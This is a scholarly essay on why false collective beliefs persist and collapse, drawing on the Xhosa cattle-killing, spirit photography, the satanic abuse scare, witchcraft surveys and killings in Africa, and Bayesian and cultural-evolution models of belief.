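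Bradford and Qotole dispute his translation. A standard dictionary defined the verb *gogotya* as refusing to believe or obey an *igogo*, a type of seer, so the name would describe what these people did, not their social class. The evidence about rich councillors doesn't depend on what the word means, but if his translation is wrong, there is less reason to think that the Xhosa themselves saw the split as one between sharing and selling.

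Peires also calls lungsickness a necessary cause of the movement. Bradford and Qotole point out that Gqoba and the others who debated the events in his newspaper wrote only one sentence about the epidemic and far more about poison and witchcraft. This does not refute Peires, since people can be wrong about their own motives. Peires's dates are a bigger problem for his claim, because by those dates the disease had reached the Xhosa under British rule more than a year before Nongqawuse's vision.

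Peires had also identified Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliath, a former servant of an Anglican archdeacon, which would explain the Christian elements in the prophecies. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, argues that this identification was a rumour from 1856 that Peires revived. Missionaries and earlier Xhosa prophets had already spread Christian ideas, so the prophecies could have contained them even if Mhlakaza was not Goliath.

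Colonial officials falsely believed that the chiefs had ordered the killing to start a war, and Grey's government used this belief to justify taking the land. Gqoba answered that people preparing for war make shields and forge weapons, whereas the Xhosa had been building houses and digging grain pits. The war never came, but officials could always say that they had prevented it, and Bradford and Qotole found the supposed plot still repeated in a history book from the 1990s. Unlike the prophecy, the officials' belief had no date attached, and it lasted more than a century longer.

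### Spirits and fairies in photographs

In 1862 William Mumler, a Boston engraver who dabbled in photography, produced a picture of himself beside a shadowy woman. He said she was a cousin who had died about twelve years earlier. Customers soon paid him for portraits with their own dead relatives, and many recognised the faces.

Photography was new enough to puzzle professionals. J. W. Black, a leading Boston photographer, examined one of Mumler's pictures and admitted he could not make one like it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Meet Mr. Mumler*. But *The Case Against Spirit Photographs* (Patrick and Smith, 1921) reports that in February 1863 sceptics showed that one supposed spirit was a living Bostonian whom Mumler had photographed a few weeks before. Mumler later moved to New York, where the authorities charged him with fraud in 1869.

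The hearing lasted seven days. Photographers explained how to produce ghosts, for example by adding a lens to the camera or by laying one plate over another and shining light through it, and showed the court ghost photographs they had made. But other photographers, who did not believe in spirits, swore that they had prepared the plates and adjusted the camera for Mumler and a ghost had still appeared. Papers Past's *A Swindling Spiritualist*, a newspaper report from that year, calls this testimony startling. The judge said he might personally believe Mumler was a trickster, but "the prosecution had failed to prove the case", according to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*.

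The experts had proved that someone could fake such pictures, but not how Mumler had faked his. Connecticut College gives this as the main reason he went free, and National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'* notes that some people took the result as proof that the spirits were real. Patrick and Smith wrote that Mumler then apparently gave up spirit photography, but he went back to it. His later customers included Abraham Lincoln's widow.

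In 1875, police raided the Paris studio of the spirit photographer Édouard Buguet and found a stock of cardboard heads and a dummy. He made a full confession in court, but sitter after sitter testified for him and insisted that their pictures were real. Buguet pointed out that three customers had recognised the same face, one as a mother, one as a sister and one as a friend. The court sentenced him to a year in prison, and English spiritualists said that someone had bribed him to confess. Witch courts had accepted confessions to impossible crimes, often made under torture, whereas Buguet's sitters rejected a confession to an ordinary fraud backed by physical evidence.

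The best-known fake spirits came from Cottingley in Yorkshire, where Elsie Wright, sixteen, and her cousin Frances Griffiths, nine, photographed fairies in 1917. The fairies were pictures they had copied from a children's book, cut out and fixed in place with hatpins. Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, published the photographs in the *Strand* magazine in December 1920, writing that experts had checked them. According to The Victorian Web, he thought they must be either a milestone in human history or "the most elaborate and ingenious hoax ever played upon the public".

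For decades the cousins answered vaguely or avoided the question. In 1965 Elsie told a reporter that the pictures showed "figments of our imagination". The sceptic James Randi reported in 1978 that computer enhancement had revealed strings holding up the fairies, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Cottingley Fairies*. He was wrong about the method, though the pictures were fakes. The *British Journal of Photography* concluded in the early 1980s that they were fakes, and in February 1983 Elsie wrote to its editor, Geoffrey Crawley, that the fairies were entirely her own "jocular brain-child". Conan Doyle had died long before (Ferguson, 2025, *Power at play in paranormal history*).

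The confession came 62 years after the *Strand* article and was incomplete. Frances admitted the first four photographs were fakes, but defended the fifth until her death in 1986 and said she had often seen real fairies by the stream.

Neither spirit photographs nor the Cottingley fairies became a mass false belief in the sense that witchcraft did, because newspapers mocked them from the start and most people could safely do so too. They are still useful evidence of how people treat a picture of something they hope is true. A customer who recognised a dead child's face in a photograph believed they had better evidence than any expert.

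### The satanic abuse scare

In 1980 the Canadian psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and his patient Michelle Smith published *Michelle Remembers*, about memories of satanic ceremonies that Smith had recovered in therapy. Over the next decade many therapists, police officers and social workers came to believe that secret cults were abusing and murdering children. Child sexual abuse was real and had long been neglected, so people were understandably reluctant to doubt a child.

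The largest case began in August 1983, when a mother told police that Ray Buckey, a teacher at the McMartin preschool in Manhattan Beach, California, had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families, naming Buckey as a suspect and asking parents to question their children. Therapists then interviewed some 400 children and concluded that about 360 were victims. The therapists told children that their classmates had already revealed the secrets, praised those who described abuse and criticised those who denied it. Some children described underground tunnels, animal sacrifices and teachers who could fly.

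Prosecutors charged seven people and dropped the charges against five in 1986. In 1990 a jury acquitted Buckey's mother of everything and Buckey of most counts, and a second jury could not agree on the rest. Prosecutors then gave up, after seven years without a conviction. Several jurors from the first trial said they believed someone had molested the children but that the interviews made it impossible to tell who. Many of the judges who stopped convicting witches had likewise rejected the evidence while still believing in witchcraft.

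The psychologist Sena Garven and colleagues tested the McMartin interview methods in 1998. A stranger visited preschool classes and read a story. A week later, interviewers asked the children about things the visitor had not done. With leading questions alone, children wrongly agreed 17 per cent of the time. When interviewers also used praise, criticism and claims about what other children had said, the figure rose to 58 per cent. The interviews lasted only a few minutes, much less than those at McMartin, but the false accusations were also far milder than rape.

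Suggestion could also give adults false memories. In a 1995 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell, 24 people read an invented story about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, which they thought came from a relative. About a quarter came to remember the event, at least in part. Getting lost is a common childhood experience, so the experiment does not show how easily suggestion could create memories of human sacrifice.

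Loftus's research on memory also helped give misinformation research its name. *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026) found that papers by Loftus's research community were the largest established body of work on "misinformation" before 2016, when the word became associated with social media. In the earlier research, it meant misleading information that alters a witness's memory.

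Two official studies then looked for the cults. Kenneth Lanning, an FBI specialist in crimes against children, tended to believe the first stories he heard in 1983. By 1992, when he published a guide for investigators, he had advised on many cases and found little or no evidence of organised satanic murder. He argued that a conspiracy of this size would need many people to keep quiet and would leave bodies behind. Believers replied that the cults were expert at destroying evidence, and they took the missing bodies as a sign of that skill.

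The British government commissioned the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine to study 84 cases of alleged ritual abuse. Her 1994 report found evidence of ritual in three of them, where the abusers had used it to control their victims, but no satanic cult in any of the 84. She also found that much of what adults presented as children's testimony was the adults' own interpretation.

Courts restricted the evidence as well. In 1994 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled that if a defendant could show signs of suggestive interviewing, prosecutors would have to prove before trial that the children's statements were reliable. New Hampshire's highest court required a similar check on recovered memories in 1997. Like the Spanish Inquisition's instructions of 1614, these rules made cases harder to prove without addressing whether the crime was possible.

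The scare died down in the courts, but the story came back after October 2017, when an anonymous writer called Q began posting on the internet forum 4chan. Followers of QAnon, the movement that grew out of these posts, believed that Satan-worshipping child abusers secretly ran the government. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues credit earlier writers with noticing the resemblance to the 1980s scare, and point out that both scares prompted a wave of research on misinformation.

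### Whether a date makes a difference

The satanic abuse stories of the 1980s were mostly about the past, so there was no set date on which they could be proved wrong. Some claims could be checked. In 1985 archaeologists searched for the McMartin tunnels and found none, but parents later hired another archaeologist, who said the tunnels had existed. Spirit photographers made no dated claims either, and they had excuses for individual failures. When Mumler had to work in someone else's house with their equipment, he produced no spirits and said his influence had not been in contact with the chemicals for long enough.

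The cattle-killing ended within thirteen months, while the abuse scare lasted more than a decade and spirit photography still attracted believers after sixty years. This fits the idea that a false belief is easier to end when it makes a dated prediction, perhaps because everyone learns of the failure together. In February 1857, believers saw an ordinary sunset and knew their neighbours had seen it too, whereas Mumler's customers each judged their own picture.

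But dates can't be the whole explanation, because the prophecy survived several failed dates. QAnon is an even clearer counterexample. In the first message, Q said that Hillary Clinton would be arrested on 30 October 2017. Many followers later expected mass arrests on 20 January 2021, the day Joe Biden became president, and some then moved the date to 4 March. In a PRRI poll taken after all three dates had passed, 15 per cent of Americans agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles controlled the government, the media and finance. Some of them may have agreed without much thought, but the failed predictions had clearly not ended the belief.

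The key difference between the Xhosa and QAnon's followers may have been how much they suffered for being wrong. Xhosa believers destroyed their own food, so each new date left them hungrier and less able to wait for another. Most QAnon followers could go to work as usual the day after a failed prediction. In the abuse scare, as in the witch trials, the accused suffered most from the mistake. The cattle-killing therefore differed from the other cases both in having dates and in who suffered when the belief proved false, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these two differences.

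These cases are also famous because they ended in a famine, a trial or a late confession, so they are weak evidence of how false beliefs usually end. But a single case can refute a general rule. A belief can survive a confession or a failed date, as Buguet's trial and August 1856 show. At least five other prophets were active among the Xhosa in 1855, and none of them persuaded most of the nation to kill its cattle. To judge how unusual Nongqawuse's movement was, historians would need to know how many such prophecies lost their followers the first time they failed, and few people would have recorded those.

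## Surveys and field studies where witchcraft is still feared

Pollsters can reach people who suspect a neighbour of witchcraft but never act on it, which historians rarely can. The economist Boris Gershman's *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (2022) combines six rounds of Pew Research Center surveys, run between 2008 and 2017, of more than 140,000 people in 95 countries and territories. Over 40 per cent said they believed in witchcraft, with national figures ranging from 9 per cent in Sweden to 90 per cent in Tunisia. That corresponds to nearly a billion adults, not counting China or India, where Pew did not ask.

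### Two beliefs in one question

Pew's interviewers asked people whether they believed "in the evil eye, or that certain people can cast curses or spells" that make something bad happen to another person. This question combines two different beliefs. The evil eye is harm done by an envious glance, whether or not the person glancing intends it, while witchcraft is deliberate harm. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* (Willard, Rosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that people blamed a stain on a new dress on another guest's compliments. Someone who fears envious looks but thinks nobody can cast spells would have to answer yes to Pew, so the totals may exaggerate belief in witchcraft. Gershman used the question because no other relevant one appeared in all six rounds. He thinks a billion is an undercount, since some believers will not admit it to an interviewer.

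Surveys that ask separately about the evil eye and curses suggest that treating them as one belief is not always a large problem. *Traditional Beliefs and Health Behaviors* (Álvarez-Pereira, Cá and colleagues, 2025) found that 54 per cent of the mothers and pregnant women surveyed in rural Guinea-Bissau believed in the evil eye and 59 per cent believed that people can curse others. Nobody has shown that the figures are as close in Tunisia.

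Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Dementia Awareness Challenges in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Spittel, Kraus and Maier, 2022) reports a survey of 1,137 people in Ghana, most of them school students. About 45 per cent said they believed in witchcraft, but 57 per cent said it worked and could cause harm, so at least one respondent in ten said witchcraft could cause harm without saying they believed in it. Figures like these are precise enough to distinguish Sweden from Tunisia, but not to rank countries a few points apart.

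### Who believes, and where

People with education beyond secondary school were about 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to believe in witchcraft than people in the same country with primary schooling or less. The gap between people in a very good and a very bad financial situation was 6 to 7 points. These differences are small for a belief that over 40 per cent of respondents hold, and many educated and well-off people share it. The belief also coexists with religion. About 95 per cent of those who believed in witchcraft called themselves Christian or Muslim, and people who believed in God were about 22 points more likely to believe in witchcraft than people who did not.

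Gershman then compared belief in each country with 60 other characteristics. Belief was more common where courts and governments worked badly. In a country one standard deviation higher on a rule-of-law index, the share of believers was about 9 percentage points lower, after adjusting for income, religiosity and geography. In countries with many believers, people also trusted each other less, valued tradition above creativity and felt less control over their lives. He suggests that people avoid offending their neighbours for fear of witches or of being accused of witchcraft, and that this keeps order where the police and courts do not. Although he measures belief rather than trials, his explanation resembles the argument that weak central courts allowed Europe's witch-hunts to grow.

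Belief in witchcraft was most common in countries at a middling level of economic development, and less common in both poorer and richer ones. He suggests, and admits that he is speculating, that the early stages of growth revive the fear of witches by bringing inequality and migration, and that later stages reduce it by bringing security. Similarly, an earlier study of villages in eastern Sierra Leone found that worry about witches was greatest in places halfway between subsistence farming and growing crops for sale.

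All these findings are correlations. Fear of witches may make people distrust their neighbours, but distrust may also make people quicker to suspect their neighbours of witchcraft, and a corrupt police force could cause both. Some of the links could also be due to chance, since testing 60 unrelated characteristics at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about three significant results. Chance is a smaller worry here because many of the links survived several different sets of controls. The upside-down U needs the most care. It comes from comparing different countries at roughly the same time, so it does not show that belief in any one country rose and then fell.

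### Rain and murder in Tanzania

In some of these countries people still kill supposed witches. The Tanzanian government counted 3,072 such killings between 1970 and 1988 in Sukumaland, the western part of the country where most people are ethnic Sukuma. For *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005), the economist Edward Miguel asked village councils in Meatu, a Sukuma district, to list their murders, droughts and floods from 1992 to 2002. He could then compare good and bad years within each of 67 villages.

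Villages averaged 0.09 witch murders a year. In a year of drought or flood, a village had about 0.085 more, bringing the rate to roughly double that of ordinary years. Other murders did not increase. Nearly all the victims were women, their average age was 58, and the killers were typically relatives. Killings can't cause a drought, so the link can't run in the other direction.

The result weakened when Miguel also controlled for anything that affected the whole district in a given year, such as the floods of 1998. The estimate fell to 0.056, and there was a 14 per cent chance of a result at least that large if rain made no difference. The weather reports are also uncertain because they come from officials' memories, although these agreed fairly well with the one rain gauge in the district.

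The reasons residents gave for the killings did not fit their timing. In a follow-up survey of 182 residents, 95 per cent said that people attacked witches for causing a death, and only 5 per cent mentioned drought. But killings did not rise in years of epidemics, when there were presumably more deaths to blame on witches. Drought and flood made people poorer, while epidemics did not. Villages with extreme rainfall in 2001 were about 25 per cent worse off. Miguel concludes that lost income is a main cause of the killings, and suggests that a sincere belief in witches helps relatives justify them to themselves and the neighbours. He doubts that households kill to save food, because even the poorest could usually afford maize, and many of the murders came in June and July, when the new harvest was already coming in. How lost income leads to murder therefore remains unclear.

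However, poverty was not enough to cause killings without the belief in witches. Sukuma regions have 12 per cent of Tanzania's population and two-thirds of its reported witch killings, though many other regions are also poor and dry. Killings can therefore double from one year to the next while belief stays the same, so they are as poor a measure of belief as the number of trials was in Europe. He also points to South Africa's Northern Province, where witch killings dropped sharply after the government introduced an old-age pension in the early 1990s. Much else changed in those years, but if the pension was responsible, it presumably worked by making old women a source of income, not by persuading anyone that witches do not exist.

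His account also gives a reason the belief is hard to shake. Droughts end and most illnesses pass, so a family that kills a supposed witch at the worst moment will usually see things improve, which reinforces the belief without any court or torture.

### Believers who distrust believers

*The Social Consequences of Traditional Religion in Contemporary Africa* (Le Rossignol, Lowes and Nunn, 2024) reports experiments with 1,120 people in the north of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About 73 per cent held strong or very strong beliefs in *bokoko*, a Lingala word for a set of traditional beliefs about ancestors and spirits that includes witchcraft. Each participant played games for money with randomly chosen partners they never met. They learned a few facts about each partner, including age group, education and strength of belief in *bokoko*.

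In one game, the player divided 1,000 Congolese francs, about half a day's wage, between themselves and the partner. Players gave about 450 francs on average, and about 20 fewer to a strong believer. In another, the player chose which of two people would divide the money, and so had to guess who would be more generous. Strong believers were 35 percentage points less likely to be chosen. In the last game, the player could pay 200 francs to add 1,000 to the partner's money or take 1,000 away. Players were about five percentage points less likely to reward a strong believer and four percentage points more likely to punish one.

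Over the full set of games, a believer would earn about 11 per cent less than an otherwise identical non-believer in the city and 10 per cent less in the villages. (The paper gives 12.4 and 11.1 per cent, which is how much *more* the non-believer would earn.)

Gershman cites an earlier version of this research as support for the claim that witchcraft beliefs reduce trust, which slightly overstates what it shows. The researchers could randomly assign partners but not the players' own beliefs, so the games show how people treat a known believer, not how believing affects a person. Players with strong beliefs did give less, but they may have differed from the others in many other ways.

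More surprisingly, strong believers also treated other strong believers worse. Nearly everyone knew that the belief was common, yet they still associated it with dishonesty and jealousy. The effect was larger among richer and better-educated players, and in villages where Christian missionaries had been more active in colonial times. Contempt for people who believed in witches spread along with disbelief in eighteenth-century England, but in this part of Congo it has spread among believers themselves.

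Some people also have practical reasons to keep such beliefs. Butinda, Lameke and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of African Traditional Religion for Economic Behavior*, studied beer sellers in eastern Congo who kept too little stock because they overestimated the risk of theft. The researchers gave them access, at randomly chosen times, to rituals they could not normally afford. Le Rossignol and colleagues cite this work as evidence that traditional religion can encourage investment. A seller who feels protected may buy more beer and earn more, and so have good reason to think the ritual worked, even though it cannot stop a thief.

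### What schools and doctors can change

Educated people may be less superstitious because of what they learned, or because sceptical families keep their children in school longer. School reforms help separate these explanations, because they make some children stay longer whatever their parents think. Mocan and Pogorelova (2017), in *Compulsory schooling laws and formation of beliefs*, used reforms in 14 European countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. People who stayed in school longer because of the reforms were less likely to believe in lucky charms or to take horoscopes into account in daily life.

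This is good evidence that schooling can weaken superstition. But few Europeans of that generation feared witches, and people can give up horoscopes without risk, whereas to stop guarding against a witch they have to be confident that she is harmless. The African evidence is mixed. Congolese players who had finished secondary school were less likely to hold strong traditional beliefs. In Ghana, Spittel and colleagues found no difference by education, but this was a weak test because most of their respondents were still at school. *Supernatural Beliefs about Illness and Modern Medicine Use* (Sievert, 2024) found that in Kananga, a Congolese city, people's tendency to blame illness on the supernatural was unrelated to education, age or wealth.

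One reason may be that science lessons don't explain why one sick child dies and another recovers. In Guinea-Bissau, 93 per cent of the women knew that mosquitoes cause malaria and 65 per cent could name the correct cause of diarrhoea, but 33 per cent blamed witchcraft when children with diarrhoea died. A mother can accept that germs made her child ill and still blame witchcraft because her child died and the neighbour's recovered. Anthropologists have known since the 1930s that people use witchcraft to explain such differences.

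More specific information does better. In Kananga, where 93 per cent of people attributed epilepsy to supernatural forces, Sievert showed 800 people one of two videos at random. In one, local doctors explained the causes of epilepsy and said that the city had an effective treatment. The other was about children's games. About a week later, people who had seen the doctors were 20.8 percentage points less likely to think epilepsy could have a supernatural cause. They were also 9 points less likely to think so of other illnesses, which the video did not cover. They or their acquaintances used 10.9 per cent of the vouchers for a free hospital consultation, compared with 7.5 per cent in the other group, so at least some of them were not just telling the interviewer what she wanted to hear. The change in belief came from people who had not known that Kananga had medicine for epilepsy.

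The newest trial, by Álvarez-Pereira and colleagues, lasted much longer. They divided 180 villages in Guinea-Bissau into three equal groups. One received a health campaign that referred to traditional beliefs and included traditional healers, another received the same information from health workers alone, and the third received nothing. After three rounds of meetings and videos over a year and a half, the campaign with healers had reduced belief in traditional causes of malnutrition by 8 points and malnutrition itself by 5. It worked mainly on people with the strongest traditional beliefs. Its effects on other health outcomes were inconsistent.

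Both trials changed what people thought about particular illnesses, but neither shows that anyone stopped believing in witches. A villager who no longer blames a curse for malnutrition can still blame one for a sudden death. Even so, people who blame witchcraft for fewer misfortunes have fewer occasions to accuse someone.

Having heard of a disease may not stop people from linking its symptoms to witchcraft. In the Ghanaian survey, 27 per cent of people who knew the word "dementia" or "Alzheimer's" associated roaming around with witchcraft, compared with 19 per cent of those who knew neither.

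### Laws against accusers

Britain made public accusations of witchcraft illegal in what is now Tanzania in 1928, and the law remains largely unchanged. It did not prevent the thousands of killings in Sukumaland, which all took place while it was in force. Without a similar region that had no such law, nobody can tell whether it prevented others.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Tanzanian police arrested 1,622 people in connection with witch killings, but courts convicted seven. Witnesses were scarce because the killers were often the victim's relatives. In the late 1970s the regional government arrested 897 suspects, but it gave up the campaign after twelve of them died in custody. Officials who pursued the killers also risked appearing to side with witches. In France, the Parlement of Paris could reduce executions without changing anyone's mind because villagers needed a court to execute a witch,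 whereas the Tanzanian killers used machetes and needed no court.

Gershman reports that people in many developing countries ignored such laws. Enforcing them sometimes increased fear, because villagers thought the state was now protecting witches. He expects laws and school lessons to work only where courts already keep order and people have some protection against bad harvests and illness. This is plausible and would explain the Tanzanian failure, but he has not tested it.

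Mauritius has a different law, which bans the practice of magic. Police sometimes arrest practitioners, newspapers call their services a scam, and people expose them on Facebook. Practitioners still advertise on social media and on posters at bus stops. Mauritius is a high-income country, and the 445 adults whom Willard and colleagues interviewed there in one study had an average of twelve years of schooling. Belief in witchcraft can evidently persist in a country with schools, phones and modern courts. Accusations there are fairly rare and mild, though, which may matter more to the people who would otherwise be accused than whether the belief persists.

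### Why one survey cannot show a decline

Pew surveyed each country only once, so its data cannot show whether belief is rising or falling anywhere. Gershman treats answers from 2008 and 2017 as comparable because he assumes that such beliefs change slowly. The assumption is reasonable, but his figures cannot be used as evidence for it. Le Rossignol and colleagues state that traditional belief in Africa has not declined, but their map of it uses surveys from 2008 to 2012, which is too short a period to show whether it has.

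If each generation believed in witchcraft less than the one before, young people should be less likely to believe than old people. In the Pew data, a twenty-year-old is slightly more likely to believe than a similar sixty-year-old, by at most about 3 percentage points. This is only a hint, because people may lose some of their fear as they grow older, and a single survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of being born later. Separating them would require asking the same question in the same country decades apart.

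Even an accurate survey of belief can be a poor guide to the future. If Waters's dating of the decline in Britain is right, a poll there in 1890 would have found that most people still believed in witchcraft, in a country full of railways and newspapers, and about two generations later only a fringe would have.

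## Models of why false beliefs last and how they collapse

Anthropologists, psychologists and economists have used models, some in words and some in equations, to try to explain why a belief survives years of failed charms and then fades within a few generations. A model can show that a mechanism is enough to make a false belief last or collapse, but not that the mechanism was at work in a particular case, and several models often fit the same history.

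### The poison oracle

In the late 1920s the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa, who blamed witches for all kinds of misfortune. He wrote in *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events* that witches as the Azande imagined them "clearly cannot exist", but he thought the belief gave them a coherent way to explain bad luck and a standard way to respond to it.

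The Azande put important questions to an oracle by giving a chicken a poison called *benge* and reading the answer from its effect on the bird. Sometimes the answer was yes and then, immediately afterwards, no to the same question. Polanyi (1952), in *The Stability Of Beliefs*, reports that Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations the Azande had ready for such contradictions. For example, someone might have gathered the wrong kind of poison or broken a taboo, or the angry owners of the forest where the poison creeper grew might have spoiled it. Each explanation is an auxiliary assumption, and some strengthened the main belief, since a failure blamed on witchcraft counted as further proof of witchcraft.

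Evans-Pritchard asked the Azande what would happen if they gave a bird the poison without the ritual words. They didn't know and didn't care, because nobody would waste good poison on such a test. If the bird died anyway, they would have concluded that the poison was bad.

Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought such beliefs last because people meet objections one at a time and answer each by relying on their other beliefs, which nobody is questioning at that moment. A rival idea, such as that *benge* is an ordinary poison, would need many observations to support it, but people dismiss each one as it comes. He saw the same pattern in Soviet political trials. When a Polish underground leader was the only one of twelve defendants who refused to confess, his accusers took his refusal as evidence that the other confessions were genuine.

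If people could always answer every objection, as this account implies, nobody would leave such a system. Yet Polanyi illustrates his point with quotations from a former Marxist and a former Freudian. The Azande may also have been less certain than the account suggests. Geschiere's *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later* contrasts Evans-Pritchard's orderly system with the uncertainty and disorder that recent researchers emphasise.

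*Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) gives a different reason why failures changed beliefs so little. An experiment tests a theory only if the hidden causes work with mechanical regularity. The Dinka, who live in what is now South Sudan, thought Divinity could refuse a particular sacrifice. To someone who believes that, a failed sacrifice is no more reason to doubt that Divinity exists than a neighbour's refusal of a request is to doubt that the neighbour exists.

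### How much one failure should count

The psychologist Samuel Gershman (not Boris Gershman, who analysed the Pew surveys) argues in *How to never be wrong* (2018) that a perfectly rational person could also hold on to a belief when its predictions fail. In his example, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling it, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it did not exist.

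Gershman uses Bayes' rule, a formula for how far new evidence should change a probability. Suppose a family is 95 per cent sure that a witch has made their child ill, and they pay a healer for a counter-charm. They think the healer has a 50 per cent chance of performing it properly. If a witch did cause the illness and the healer performs the charm properly, the child has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. Otherwise the chance is 30 per cent, because some children get better anyway.

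The child does not recover. Before this, the family thought the chance of a witch together with a proper charm was 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and in that case the chance of no recovery was 0.1. In all other cases, which add up to 0.525, it was 0.7. The overall chance of no recovery was therefore

0.475 × 0.1 + 0.525 × 0.7 = 0.415

To find the new belief in the witch, the family takes the part of this total in which there is a witch, with or without a proper charm:

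(0.475 × 0.1 + 0.475 × 0.7) / 0.415 ≈ 0.92

To find their new trust in the charm, they take the part in which the healer did it properly. This includes the 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance that there was a proper charm but no witch:

(0.475 × 0.1 + 0.025 × 0.7) / 0.415 ≈ 0.16

The family's belief in the witch has barely moved, from 0.95 to 0.92, while their trust in the charm has dropped from 0.5 to 0.16. They now think the healer made a mistake, and their reasoning is sound. The result depends on their having doubted the charm from the start, which let them blame the healer. If their trust in the charm had also started at 0.95, both figures would have fallen to 0.78.

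But this mechanism only slows the loss of belief. Suppose the family tries a new healer after each failure and gives each one the same 50 per cent trust. Their belief in the witch falls to 0.86 after the second failure and 0.54 after the fifth, and after the sixth they think there is probably no witch. Few families would go through six healers, and a single recovery would double their odds of a witch, more than offsetting one failure.

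Gershman thinks beliefs are especially hard to disprove when people expect a few strong causes that nearly always work. In one experiment he describes, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time supposed that something hidden was blocking it, and did not put the failures down to chance. He cautions that wishful thinking could make people just as stubborn, and he considers it unresolved whether people really reason from such expectations.

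### Failures that nobody hears about

Most people learn about charms and healers from other people. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) studied how this affects divination, the use of magic to discover hidden facts. Hong spent four months among the Yi and Wa, two farming peoples in south-west China. Villagers treat diviners much as they treat doctors. They compare reputations, get second opinions and accept that even good ones make mistakes. To learn which animal will appease the spirit behind an illness, a Yi client has one diviner read the bubbles in a bowl of egg yolk and water. A second diviner may then check this by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the whole procedure until they are favourable, so every client who persists gets a confirmed diagnosis.

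When 47 Yi adults said how often divination and magic worked, their average answer was 64 per cent. Nine per cent said never.

Failures may go unreported because diviners advertise their successes, clients forget cases that don't fit, and where everyone uses divination it can seem rude to say that it failed. Using the invented figures from the previous example, suppose there are no witches and 100 sick children receive counter-charms. About 30 recover and 70 do not. A villager who hears about all 100 cases, and updates correctly after each, ends up almost certain that witches have nothing to do with the illnesses. If half the failures go unreported, the same villager hears of 30 recoveries and 35 failures and becomes more confident in witches than before, because each recovery counts for more than each failure.

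Hong and Henrich built a simulation in which each generation learns about a practice from the one before. Each simulated person tracks the evidence that the practice works (α) and the evidence that it doesn't (β), and estimates its success rate as about α/(α + β). The evidence comes from personal experience, what others report and what others do. A person uses the practice if the estimated chance of success times the benefit is larger than the cost.

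The practice actually succeeded 10 per cent of the time. People who started with no particular opinion ended up estimating 11 per cent on average. Those who started with a strong feeling that it ought to work averaged 34 per cent, and their estimates stayed high because every generation was born with the same feeling. Estimates also rose when people left failures out of their reports.

Watching others could also mislead people. If a cure is worth ten times the diviner's fee, it makes sense for a patient to pay even with only a 15 per cent chance of success in mind. Neighbours who see the payment may think the patient is confident in the diviner. This effect was small in the simulation. The average estimate of the chance of success rose from about 9 per cent when the benefit was five times the cost to about 14 per cent when it was ten or twenty times.

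None of these averages comes close to the 64 per cent that the Yi gave. A simpler explanation for their answer is that people credit the practice with whatever happens afterwards, including recoveries that would have happened anyway, as Hong and Henrich assume. If two in three patients recover without help, a diviner will seem right two times in three even if everyone reports every failure honestly.

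The simulation also doesn't explain why belief in divination declines. Hong and Henrich argue separately that scientific education makes divination seem implausible from the start and that controlled trials reveal its hidden failures. In their examples, Japan and China, the change followed military pressure from the West. But English gentlemen had stopped believing in witches long before anyone ran a controlled trial, so a false belief can decline without such trials.

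### Beliefs that spread without helping anyone

Many historians and social scientists have assumed that somebody must have profited from the witch-hunts, whether the clergy, the rich, men in general or the officials who collected fees. *‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) argues that these explanations have failed. The documents show people who were afraid of witches and contain no trace of a hidden plan. The hunts were also erratic, breaking out, killing many people, and then stopping. Women often made the accusations, and about a quarter of the victims were men.

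Yet the theory of diabolism looks as if someone had designed it to keep the hunts going. The sabbath gave every witch accomplices, night flight meant that the accomplices could live far away, and the doctrine of the exceptional crime allowed the torture that produced their names. Hofhuis and Boudry explain this by cultural evolution, in which ideas vary and people copy some more than others. For example, a judge who asks a suspect who else was at the sabbath will hold more trials, get more confessions and perhaps write a treatise, so more judges will learn his questions than those of a judge who asks only about the neighbour's dead cow. After a few decades the questions about the sabbath are standard practice, though nobody chose them because they prolonged hunts. Hofhuis and Boudry compare the process to a virus that spreads at its host's expense.

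Their main example is Trier, around 1590. After years of terrible weather, a boy confessed to visiting a witches' sabbath and described the people he had seen there. Earlier investigators had usually settled for up to twenty names from each suspect, but one suspect at Trier named sixty accomplices. The victims included Dietrich Flade, the head of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. Hundreds of people were burned, and the city's reputation was ruined.

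Some of the design was deliberate, however. Kramer wrote the *Malleus* to get more witches convicted, and told judges how to do it. Hofhuis and Boudry also object to the older theories because Catholics often tried Catholics, but Leeson and Russ's theory of competing churches predicts that. The best evidence for the evolutionary account would be places where one ingredient was missing. Hunts did stay smaller where belief in the sabbath was weak, but such places differed in other ways too. The evolutionary account also concerns the hunts more than the fear of harmful magic, which was much older and outlasted them.

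### False beliefs that help a group

A false belief can also last because it is useful. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra (2017), in *Why being wrong can be right*, describe Bulambika, a village in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that a Hutu militia regularly raided. In 2012 an elder dreamed that the ancestors had taught him to make young men bulletproof. He tried the spell on a goat and shot at it, and the goat survived.

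After that, the young men stayed to fight instead of running away, at first with only machetes. They believed the protection lasted hours or days, and only if a fighter kept certain rules, such as not drinking rainwater or eating zucchini. When a fighter died, the others concluded that he had probably broken a rule. The village gradually captured guns and drove the militia out, and by March 2015 it had been at peace for two years.

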